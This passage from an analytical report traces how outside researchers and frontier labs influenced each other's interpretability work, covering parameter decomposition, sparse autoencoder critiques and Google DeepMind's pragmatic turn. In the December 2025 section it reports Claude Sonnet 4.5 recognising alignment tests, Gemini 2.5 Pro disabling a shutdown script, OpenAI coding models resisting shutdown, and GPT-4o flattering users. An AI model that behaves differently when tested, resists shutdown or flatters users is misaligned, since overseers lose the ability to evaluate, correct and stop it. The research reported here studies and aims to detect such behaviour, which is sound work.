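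Having lab staff among the review's authors creates a similar difficulty. If Anthropic later works on one of the review's problems, that may be because Joshua Batson or Jack Lindsey, both at Anthropic, added it to the review. The review is good evidence that lab staff and outsiders agreed on many of the field's problems in early 2025, but poor evidence that either group got them from the other.

### What the labs ask for

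Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* came out three months later. Amodei writes that Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to reach the point where it "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compares the eventual tool to a brain scan. A developer would use it to find faults in a model, retrain the model, and then check whether the faults were gone. He argues that developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on the scan's results, because the scan would then stop being an independent check.

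He urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on interpretability, and warns them that Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from it. He wants governments to make companies disclose how they test their models, and to restrict chip exports to China, which he thinks would allow more time. He mainly asks academics and independent researchers to join the work in much larger numbers. He also complains that parts of academia resist the subject, citing reports that a leading conference had rejected a popular workshop on weak grounds.

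Amodei's goal is to diagnose faults in frontier models. He does not tell outsiders which questions to work on, but accepting his goal means accepting a division of labour in which outsiders can develop diagnostic methods and a lab has to carry out the diagnosis.

Anthropic's interpretability team has published a series of short notes, *Circuits Updates*, since May 2023. The team asks readers to treat them like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. In the July 2024 edition, Chris Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's main problem. He credited much of the progress since then to Anthropic's papers and a paper by Cunningham's outside team, and listed five remaining hurdles.

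In another note, Olah suggested that most features may be too rare for current methods to find. Anthropic had trained an autoencoder with 13 million features, some of which represented neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude can also describe small coffee shops and street corners there. If each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such places, the model may have a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Olah left open whether anyone could make dictionary learning efficient enough to find them, a question an outsider could study on a small model.

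The updates also show Anthropic learning from outsiders. *Toy Models* had described features as single directions. Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT then studied features that need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week, which a model can arrange in a circle. Olah wrote that their work had helped his team see that its definition mixed up two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they add together linearly. He kept only the second, which changed how Anthropic defined a basic term, though he expected most research to carry on with little change.

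In the July 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Sam Zimmerman reviewed five outside projects that used sparse autoencoders on biological models. In one of them, Simon and Zou's InterPLM, a feature that responded to a short pattern found in certain enzymes also responded to a protein that the Swiss-Prot database did not list as having the pattern. Another database confirmed that the pattern was there, so the feature had exposed a gap in Swiss-Prot. Labs had helped develop sparse autoencoders, outsiders applied them to biology, and Anthropic reported on their progress.

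### Parameter decomposition

Most of the methods in this report explain a model's activations, while parameter decomposition splits up its weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that this matters for anyone who wants to edit a model. A transcoder imitates a layer with a different kind of function, so its features do not show which weights to change.

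The method writes each matrix of weights as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{T}$$

Each piece measures how far the input points along $v_c$ and writes that amount along $u_c$. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

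For the input $(1, 0)$, the output $(2, 0)$ comes entirely from the piece containing the 2. The piece containing the 3 contributes nothing, so a researcher could delete it for this input.

In a real network there are many ways to divide up a matrix. The researchers look for pieces that add up to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and include only a few that matter for any one input. They also require that the model still works when they remove the unneeded pieces in any combination. Suppose one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Both count as needed under this rule, because removing only one shifts the output by 3. Testing only the removal of both could make them look unneeded, because their effects cancel.

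To apply this rule, a helper network gives each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every token. The researchers then multiply each piece by some number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays whole, but one with an importance of 0 can be present, absent or anything in between. The model's output should hardly change. The full training objective is

$$L = \beta_1 L_{\text{worst}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 L_{\text{few}} + \beta_4 L_{\text{rare}} + \beta_5 L_{\text{rest}}$$

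$L_{\text{random}}$ measures how much the output changes when the researchers choose the multipliers at random, and $L_{\text{worst}}$ measures how much it changes when they search for the most damaging ones. $L_{\text{few}}$ penalises high importance values, $L_{\text{rare}}$ adds a penalty for pieces that many inputs need, and $L_{\text{rest}}$ limits the part of the weights that the pieces leave out. The researchers set the five constants.

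The method took about 15 months to get from toy networks to a language model. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* reports that the first version recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. But it needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. After moving to the start-up Goodfire, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey replaced it with a version that needed less computation, described in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). They developed the method in public, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), a project from a mentoring programme called the Pivotal Fellowship, built on it within five months. The 2026 version has eight authors: four at Goodfire, three at MATS and one independent.

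They tested it on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained themselves. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 had any effect. On average, the model needed 205 of those 10,000, or about 2%, at each token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different pieces in place. The last column gives the point in the original model's training when it predicted equally well.

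| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A model that runs on 2% of its working pieces still writes recognisable text, but it performs only as well as the original did early in training. The pieces also fail the strict rule when the search for damaging multipliers runs long enough. The gap between the two models' predictions (their KL divergence) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the pieces are not completely robust, but don't think complete robustness would be desirable. Their method needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same quality of prediction, but this advantage disappeared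 when they trained both for the same goals.

The results on attention are more distinctive. The team found a pair of pieces, spread over several attention heads (the units that researchers usually study one at a time), that makes the model look back at recent words. Removing one of the pieces sharply reduced this behaviour. Olah had mentioned attention spread across heads as a problem in 2024, so the team made progress from outside the labs on a problem that a lab had also recognised.

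In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". One commenter doubted this because the method looks for pieces that are needed on few tokens, while the circuits that matter most for safety may be active on many. For example, if a model were trying to deceive its users throughout a conversation, the relevant pieces might be needed on almost every token.

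There is no clear public sign that a frontier lab had taken up parameter decomposition by October 2026, though one could be testing it privately. Anthropic was still working on activations. In the May 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, its researchers tried to predict which features would change a model's answer, using the later features that each one connects to. The June edition presented work by Anthropic Fellows on autoencoders that summarise a whole turn of a conversation.

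### Developmental interpretability

The nonprofit Timaeus and researchers at the University of Melbourne, led by Daniel Murfet, study how a neural network's structure forms during training. Their approach, developmental interpretability, uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. The theory deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour.

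Its main measure is the local learning coefficient, written $\lambda$. Take a trained network and consider all the nearby settings of its weights whose loss is higher by less than a small amount $\varepsilon$. Ignoring a possible logarithmic factor, the volume of this region shrinks with $\varepsilon$ as

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $c$ is a constant. For a model with one weight and a loss of $w^2$, the region runs from $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the valley has a flatter bottom and $\lambda$ is 1/4. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the region is 0.02 wide in the steeper valley and 0.2 wide in the flatter one. A low $\lambda$ means that many small changes to the weights make almost no difference, and the theory treats such a solution as simpler.

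The theory also predicts when a learner should move from a simple solution to a complicated one. With $n$ training examples, it favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

$$F = nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where $L$ is the average loss. Suppose that a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a $\lambda$ of 10, and a more complicated one has a loss of 0.49 and a $\lambda$ of 20. The simple one wins until $0.01n$ exceeds $10 \ln n$, which happens at about 9,100 examples. After that the complicated one wins, so what the model has learned should change abruptly. Strictly, this result applies to an ideal Bayesian learner and not to the gradient-based training of real networks. How well it carries over is the main point on which the programme depends.

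Researchers estimate $\lambda$ by starting from the trained weights, taking many small random steps while staying nearby, and recording how much the loss rises on average. They use this method because nobody can measure the volume directly in millions of dimensions. A larger average rise gives a higher estimate of $\lambda$.

In 2024 Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, Murfet and colleagues tracked the measure as a two-layer transformer trained. They used its curve to divide training into stages, then checked what the model had learned in each. The model first learned which words tend to follow which, and then longer common phrases. Later it formed attention heads that attend to the previous token, and then induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The measure is not defined in terms of language, so it is encouraging that the stages matched recognisable skills.

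Anthropic had already reported in March 2022 that language models go through a sudden change during training, which it linked to induction heads. Nanda's list of the same year used this change as an example in its section on training dynamics. The outsiders added a general measure that might find such changes without anyone knowing what to look for.

As with parameter decomposition, there is no clear public sign that Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI has adopted the approach. They would be well placed to use it, because it needs checkpoints from throughout training, which labs have for all their models.

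### Programmes that the labs have not joined

The labs probably know about the methods, since Hoogland, Murfet and Bushnaq all co-wrote the 2025 review with staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their reason may be that they doubt the methods will work on large models, or that they want results sooner. Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to more practical goals in late 2025, which makes it less likely to use methods that aim at a complete account of a network.

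These programmes were first with their particular methods, but so far they meet few of the other tests of leading. That is a failure if their purpose is to change what labs do. Sharkey's team describes its method as suitable for the models people care about, so the team will have missed its own aim if nobody ever applies the method to such models. But a lab's interest is not a measure of scientific merit, because labs choose projects partly to suit their products. A programme that only labs could validate would also hardly be independent.

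There is also a practical case for working on something the labs have passed over. Suppose that the study of activations has a 60% chance of producing a reliable way to check models, and parameter decomposition has a separate 10% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.64$$

Another group would have to raise the first programme's chance of success by 4 percentage points to do as much good there, which is a lot to expect in a crowded area. The argument is weaker if the programmes would fail for the same reason, such as large networks having no simple parts to find.

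It is also too early to count the lack of visible uptake by the labs against parameter decomposition. Anthropic published on sparse autoencoders about ten months after Conjecture's report, and the J-lens came six years after the logit lens. The first decomposition of a full language model was only six months old in October 2026. Developmental interpretability has had longer, so the lack of visible uptake counts more against it. Other researchers outside the labs have already followed the inventors of parameter decomposition by building on their method, as in the Pivotal project.

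A lab could also acquire the programme without being persuaded by it, for example if OpenAI's talks with Goodfire ended in a purchase. Only what OpenAI then did with parameter decomposition would show whether the outsiders had changed its direction.

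## Outside criticism and changes of course at the labs

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would lower the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders. In the previous two months, several papers, mostly from universities, had reported poor results with them. The team published its reasons and named some of these papers, so this is a good test of whether outside criticism changes what a lab does.

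### Three negative results

In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol tested whether autoencoders would find interpretable features in an untrained transformer. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, with random numbers. One version kept the trained word embeddings and another randomised those too. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector every time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation.

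They trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens and sampled 100 features from each. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature, then read passages with some words marked and used the description to judge whether the marks were in the right places. Features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones, and both scored far better than the control. The usual measures of autoencoder quality were also broadly similar.

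The team also found a difference that these scores had missed. For each feature they calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as it should if later features are more abstract. In random models it stayed low. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the scores than against the features. It was also less of a surprise to Anthropic than it might have been, since Bricken's team had shuffled a model's weights in 2023 and found many single-word features. Outsiders have kept asking the question, most recently in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

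The other January paper, *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford, tested steering. For its examples, a language model answers each instruction twice, once normally and once with a given concept worked in, even if the result isn't fully coherent. If the instruction asks for a soup recipe and the concept is bridges, the second answer has to include bridges in the recipe. A good steering method should push a model from the first kind of answer towards the second. Simple baselines did this better than sparse autoencoders. The result was damaging because steering Claude 3 Sonnet had been one of the most striking demonstrations of autoencoders.

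The third paper concerned probes. An ordinary linear probe scores an activation $x$ with a weighted sum of all its numbers, while a sparse probe uses only the values $c_i$ of a small set $S$ of autoencoder features:

$$s_{\text{linear}} = w \cdot x + b, \qquad s_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{i \in S} v_i c_i + b$$

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder probes with simple methods on a wide variety of datasets, including ones with few examples or wrong labels, where they expected autoencoders to help. The sparse probes did better only rarely, mainly when many labels were wrong. On sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one autoencoder feature was about as accurate as the official labels, which contained many mistakes. But simple methods were about as good at finding bad data.

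In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe their results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as "substantially more negative" than those in a post they had published a few months earlier. They "really wanted SAEs to win", but promising gains kept disappearing once they found a strong enough baseline. Three of the paper's five authors were at MIT and two, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, were at Google DeepMind, so the paper was only partly outside criticism.

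### Google DeepMind's own test

Rajamanoharan and Nanda were also among the eight signers of the March announcement. In it, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report an experiment on detecting harmful requests in a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They reasoned that a probe restricted to a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and so should do better on unfamiliar prompts.

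They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks in the test set did not appear in the training set. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as one that might quote a dangerous request but ask only for its word count. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training set and 0.999 on the test set.

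Single features could not fit the training data. Sets of about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team suspected that its autoencoders had seen too little conversation, so it trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. It also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This barely changed performance on familiar prompts but lowered it by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones with the original Gemma Scope autoencoders, which showed that they were discarding information the probe needed. If that figure is on the same scale, the probe trained on reconstructions ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly, instead of one in 1,000.

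Autoencoders did help with checking the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this clue and others before the main comparison, and removing them also helped the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues could not say why the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would perform poorly. Or the model may contain the right concepts and the autoencoder missed them. They still concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and speculated that the field had put too much effort into them. They planned to work instead on comparing models before and after training, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason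 at length before answering. They did not say that everyone should stop working on autoencoders, and they recommended that future work look for the causes of known flaws.

### Replies from defenders

Some of the replies came from another lab, Anthropic. In a public exchange with Nanda, which he copied under the announcement, Anthropic's Samuel Marks wrote that even a flawless autoencoder might not give better sparse probes. He argued that the probing test really measured whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on only a few concepts, and he hadn't seen a strong reason to expect that.

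A reader made a related point, which a little algebra makes clear. While a feature is active, its value is $c_i = e_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $e_i$ is its detector. If all the chosen features are active, the sparse probe's score is

$$\sum_{i \in S} v_i c_i + b = \Big(\sum_{i \in S} v_i e_i\Big) \cdot x + \text{constant}$$

This is another linear probe with fewer options, so it starts at a disadvantage. The reader added that a model's concept might differ slightly from the one in the researchers' labels. An autoencoder that had found the model's version would do worse on this test but might better predict when the model will refuse a request.

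Nanda replied that the gap was still a bad sign, because a tool that finds a model's concepts ought to be useful for detecting something as important as harmful intent. He also said that this experiment alone had not changed his mind. He cited failures on several other tasks and flaws such as missing features, and said that most successes seemed contrived or involved discovering things nobody was looking for.

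Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features. In earlier work, he and his colleagues took a classifier that relied on gender when it shouldn't and removed the features that looked gender-related. They didn't need any examples labelled to isolate gender, which is an advantage when such labels are hard to get. But someone later found that simply deleting gendered words from the text also did well, and Marks acknowledged that this made him less confident the technique would work on harder cases.

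*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), from the Technical University of Denmark, partially rebutted Stanford's *AxBench* more than a year later. It found that with a better procedure for choosing and labelling features, autoencoders steer almost as well as LoRA, a common lightweight fine-tuning method that the benchmark uses as a reference. This suggests that *AxBench* underrated autoencoders. However, the full procedure is supervised, so it needs labelled examples of the concept, and someone who has those could also make a steering vector. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the dictionary contains good features than that autoencoders are the easiest way to steer.

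### An academic's view of the field

Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford, defends interpretability research against most of its critics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), which he wrote for an August 2025 meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic. Some critics think neural networks are too complex to understand, and Potts replies that engineers built them and can inspect every part, whereas biologists did not build cells and cannot inspect every part of them. Others think interpretability never improves models, and he points to cases such as induction heads, whose discovery led to better designs for a different kind of language model.

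Potts found it hardest to answer the objection that interpretability wasn't helping with AI safety. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system's instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a feature at any stage. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually.

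He advised the field to do deeper theoretical work, study phenomena that people care about, produce more concrete improvements to models, and "diversify away from AI safety".

### The turn of December 2025

Google DeepMind's team went further in December. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post that Nanda published, the team gives up, for its own work, its earlier aim of reverse-engineering networks as completely as possible. It says it will choose problems by how much solving them would help make advanced AI safe, and it no longer treats better reconstruction as progress in itself. Each project now needs a "proxy task", a test on current models whose result would show progress towards the larger goal. Researchers should try simple methods first, including reading a model's written reasoning, and should normally spend about two weeks on open-ended exploration before looking for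 a proxy task.

The team changed course partly because it was disappointed with autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with few features, but it could not say how useful a somewhat lower error was. Larger autoencoders kept finding concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, with no sign that the error would go away. The team also changed course because models now showed behaviour worth explaining, such as recognising tests or resisting shutdown, and it wanted results that would matter if very powerful AI arrived within two to five years.

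Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests, but it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, made from one pair of contrasting prompts, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than the vector. The result was close to the safety success Potts could not name in August, and it used the kind of simple arithmetic that outsiders had helped to develop.

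An example from Google involved no internals at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they told it clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied. (The research group Palisade later found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted.)

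In a talk soon afterwards, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the team had found autoencoders "pretty great" for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. But they worked less well than steering vectors and probes when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

The change also had critics. One commenter on the December post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, and that requiring a practical justification would steer people away from important discoveries. Nanda and colleagues accept that some of the field should do research without such a justification, but disagree about how much. Another commenter, apparently Dan Hendrycks, welcomed the change but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems because he doubted it would work. If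 he was right, the labs ignored good advice for years, but that advice rested on a prediction, whereas the 2025 papers reported measurements.

### Who persuaded whom?

Outsiders may have persuaded Google DeepMind, the lab may have reached the same view by itself, or both may have found the same facts at about the same time. The dates show that the lab was not fully satisfied with autoencoders even before the outside papers appeared, so those papers cannot have been the only source of its doubts.

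| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| During 2024 | Nanda's team begins to judge autoencoders by what they can do, after learning little in the first half of the year |
| January 2025 | Heap and colleagues; *AxBench*; the review by Sharkey and colleagues |
| 23 February 2025 | First version of Kantamneni and colleagues' paper |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind lowers the priority of autoencoders; Anthropic publishes attribution graphs |
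| July 2025 | Nanda records an interview about his doubts |
| August 2025 | Potts's essay |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn, then Gemma Scope 2 |
| May 2026 | Jørgensen and Hansen's partial rebuttal of *AxBench* |

The lab's own experiment must have been under way before March, and Smith and colleagues repeatedly describe the other work as "parallel". But they also treat those papers as part of the reason for the decision, calling their own results disheartening but not enough by themselves to change course. They name Kantamneni's paper on probing, Wu's on steering and one by Farrell and colleagues on removing knowledge from a model. They also mention that Apollo Research had found linear probes better than autoencoders for detecting deception, and refer readers to Sharkey and colleagues for more of the method's flaws, but they do not name the Bristol paper.

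A calculation shows how outside results can matter even to a lab that has its own. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that autoencoders are a major advance. Suppose also that a practical test would fail half the time if they are, and 90% of the time if they aren't. After $n$ failures the chance that they are a major advance is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (0.9/0.5)^n}$$

One failure leaves it at 36%, and four leave it at 9%, so a lab might reasonably continue after one failure and stop after four. But the calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Kantamneni's paper shares two authors with the lab's announcement, so *AxBench* is the better example of outside evidence.

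The third explanation best fits the March decision. Once Google had released hundreds of autoencoders for free download, anyone could compare them with simple methods, and several groups did so within months. The outside papers probably made the lab more confident and led it to decide sooner. Without them, the lab would still have had its own poor result and complaints about the method, so it would probably have reached the same decision later in 2025.

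Outsiders have a stronger claim to credit for the December change of direction. In the December post, Nanda and colleagues thank nine people who had made the same points earlier and "influenced our thinking", including Potts, Stephen Casper, Jacob Steinhardt and Buck Shlegeris, who are all from outside the frontier labs. The post both adopts outsiders' ideas and acknowledges that they helped change the team's direction, which is rare. But the list also includes Marks and Lindsey, of Anthropic, and the warmest thanks go to Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind for having been right "well before we were". The team's views had also been changing for some time. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

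The team also took only some of the outsiders' advice. It agreed with Potts about studying things that matter and producing practical results. But he had recommended more theory and less focus on safety, and the team chose the opposite on both. Criticism seems to have had the most influence where it matched what the lab's researchers already wanted.

### A new suite after the lower priority

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 less than three weeks after announcing its pragmatic turn and nine months after saying the field was probably over-invested in autoencoders. A suite of that size must have taken months to prepare, so the team probably kept training autoencoders on a large scale for much of the year.

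The release is consistent with the March announcement, which had promised to keep autoencoders as a tool and called for more work on their limitations. It shows that "lower priority" meant the lab would do less research on autoencoders but still use and supply them. Someone who judged the lab's direction by its releases would have concluded that autoencoders mattered more than ever. The release may also have prolonged outside work on a method that the lab now considered less promising.

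### Why Anthropic took another course

Anthropic's researchers read the same criticism but decided differently. In March 2025 the company published attribution graphs, which depend on transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders. In the exchange with Marks, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind called this progress exciting but said autoencoders were still underperforming relative to the effort put into them. Anthropic later added steering vectors, natural language autoencoders and the J-lens, and was still publishing work on sparse features in mid-2026.

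Part of the difference comes from what people hoped autoencoders would do. Marks wrote that many people had valued them as a step towards a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents, and that these people should change their minds a lot. He had never expected that much. He saw autoencoders as a way to sort activations into rough groups with some connection to the model's workings, and believed that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague understanding should be useful already. Poor reconstruction is much less of a problem for someone who wants only a vague understanding.

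The two labs also disagree about how to do research. In their December post, Nanda and colleagues say that Lindsey's team of five starts with an interesting question, tries features, probes, steering and whatever else is available, and brings in an objective test mainly at the end. They consider the team unusually successful, and attribute this partly to good judgement and partly to being among the first to examine each new Claude model. A group in that position can reasonably keep using a tool that only suggests ideas, because it can check them by other means.

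Outside benchmarks are also less persuasive to a lab that can run its own. *AxBench* could show that autoencoders steer worse than simple methods on its tasks, but Anthropic needed to know what would work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Only Anthropic could make that comparison. When the steering vector worked better, the company used it without giving up autoencoders.

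## Publication counts, author lists and careers

Several groups have counted hundreds or thousands of papers, which helps because famous cases may not be typical. But most of these counts cover AI or language research in general, and some use data that end before work on sparse autoencoders grew rapidly.

### Who publishes, and who gets cited

The most relevant count is small. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on natural-language processing (NLP). They classified each paper by its authors' affiliations, counting it as industry if even one author worked for a for-profit company. By this measure, 50 papers were academic, 44 were from industry and 6 were from nonprofits. Of the 17 papers on interpretability or analysis, 11 were academic, 5 were from industry and 1 was from a nonprofit.

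Interpretability made up 22% of the academic papers and 11% of the industry ones. Aitken's team says such work needs little computation, which would explain why academics favour it. But the counts are small. If three of the 11 academic interpretability papers had been about something else, the academic share would have been 16%. "Industry" also includes any company, not just frontier labs.

The team mainly wanted to know how far researchers rely on companies. For each paper, they listed the datasets, pre-trained models and earlier best results it depended on, and classified those by affiliation too. Of the 100 papers, 87 used a pre-trained model, and companies had produced nearly all of those models. Among the listed works from 2022, more than half of each type had an industry author, compared with only 13.3% of that year's papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research. The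 team calls this reliance and stresses that it doesn't prove companies have captured the research agenda. The comparison also depends on the baseline. In the team's own EMNLP sample, 44% of papers had an industry author, which makes a figure above half much less surprising.

An older study, *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020), found that academics took up new topics later than industry. Hagendorff and Meding sorted 10,772 papers from three machine-learning conferences held between 2015 and 2019 by searching the affiliations for words such as "University" or "Google". They then compared how many purely academic and purely industrial papers used the then-fashionable terms "adversarial" and "reinforcement". Industry was ahead by 11.5 percentage points, and academia trailed by roughly two years.

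A two-year lag means that academia reached in 2018, for example, the share that industry had reached in 2016. It measures how quickly each group moved into a topic, not who started it. Industry was two years ahead on "adversarial" even though part of the interest in that term came from generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues invented at the University of Montreal in 2014.

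*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared academic, industrial and mixed teams across hundreds of thousands of conference papers from 1995 to 2020. It measured impact by whether a paper was among the most cited 10% after five years, and novelty by how unusual its combination of references was. Among papers from 2015, those by industry-only teams were about 74% more likely than academic ones to reach the top 10%. But in 2020 the median novelty score of academic teams was 2.8 times that of industry teams. Both differences remained after adjustment for field, team size, seniority and prestige. Industry teams also tended to cite one another, while academics cited both groups more evenly.

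If interpretability follows this pattern, outsiders publish the more unusual ideas and the labs get more of the attention. The logit lens would fit, since it appeared in a blog post and Anthropic refined it six years later. But a paper can have an unusual list of references without having a new idea, and the data end in the year that Chris Olah's group first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" in public.

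Citation comparisons have another weakness, which Hagendorff and Meding point out themselves. Companies hire successful academics, so a company's papers may get more citations because of whom it recruited. Suppose that 100 outsiders and 20 lab researchers each write one paper a year, and that both groups average 19 citations. Ten of the outsiders get 100 citations each and the other 90 get 10. If the labs hire those ten, the outside average falls to 10 and the lab average becomes

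$$\frac{20 \times 19 + 10 \times 100}{30} = 46$$

Nobody's research has changed, but the labs now appear to be more than four times as influential.

### Whether anyone uses the findings

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied the uptake of interpretability research in *From Insights to Actions*. They collected every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two main NLP conferences, along with the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, 185,384 in total. They used a program to sort the added papers by topic. The two conferences published 90 papers on interpretability and analysis in 2020 and 160 in 2023. Most citations to this work came from papers on other topics.

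The team also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners in the spring of 2024. Among those who did not work on interpretability, 60% said that it gave them research ideas. Most respondents agreed that the previous five years of progress in NLP would have been slower without interpretability findings, but few thought it would have been impossible. The survey is a rare attempt to ask directly about counterfactual effect, although the answers are opinions from people who chose to take part. Respondents who worked on interpretability thought it had made less difference than the others did, perhaps because they know more of the weak papers.

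The researchers then read several hundred papers to see how they used the interpretability work they cited. Many new methods rested on interpretability findings, but the most influential papers on other topics cited such findings without building on them. Both would have counted as uptake if the researchers had only tallied citations. The study mainly compares topics, not employers, so it supports the claim that interpretability influences NLP but not any claim about whose interpretability work does.

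### The missing count

Nobody seems to have published a count of mechanistic interpretability papers by employer for 2025 or 2026. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, covering papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. Six American universities produced 795 of these papers and five companies produced 383. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their papers than any of the universities did.

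That category is much wider than interpretability, and the sample leaves out most of the independent researchers relevant to this question. It includes a paper only if at least one author belongs to one of the eleven institutions, so it excludes work done entirely by unaffiliated researchers or by staff at EleutherAI, Apollo Research or Goodfire.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) is a broader study, covering 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research, which in this study includes interpreting highly capable systems, rose from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4%. But the study uses titles and abstracts, which do not show where authors work.

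Standard databases are a poor starting point for counting interpretability papers. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" in Scopus, a large index of academic publications, found 3 papers from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024, for a total of 35. Neel Nanda says he supervised more than 30 papers in the MATS mentoring programme over roughly the same period. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, another index, and had to collect them from the company's website.

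Counting conference papers would also distort the comparison. *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings from the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024 and 2025, has almost no results from interventions on closed-weight models. Anthropic's experiments on Claude are such interventions, and the company publishes most of them on its own site. The count would miss the logit lens too, because nostalgebraist published it on LessWrong. It would therefore omit some of the most important work by both the labs and independent researchers, and nobody knows which group's work it would undercount more.

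### Researchers who change sides

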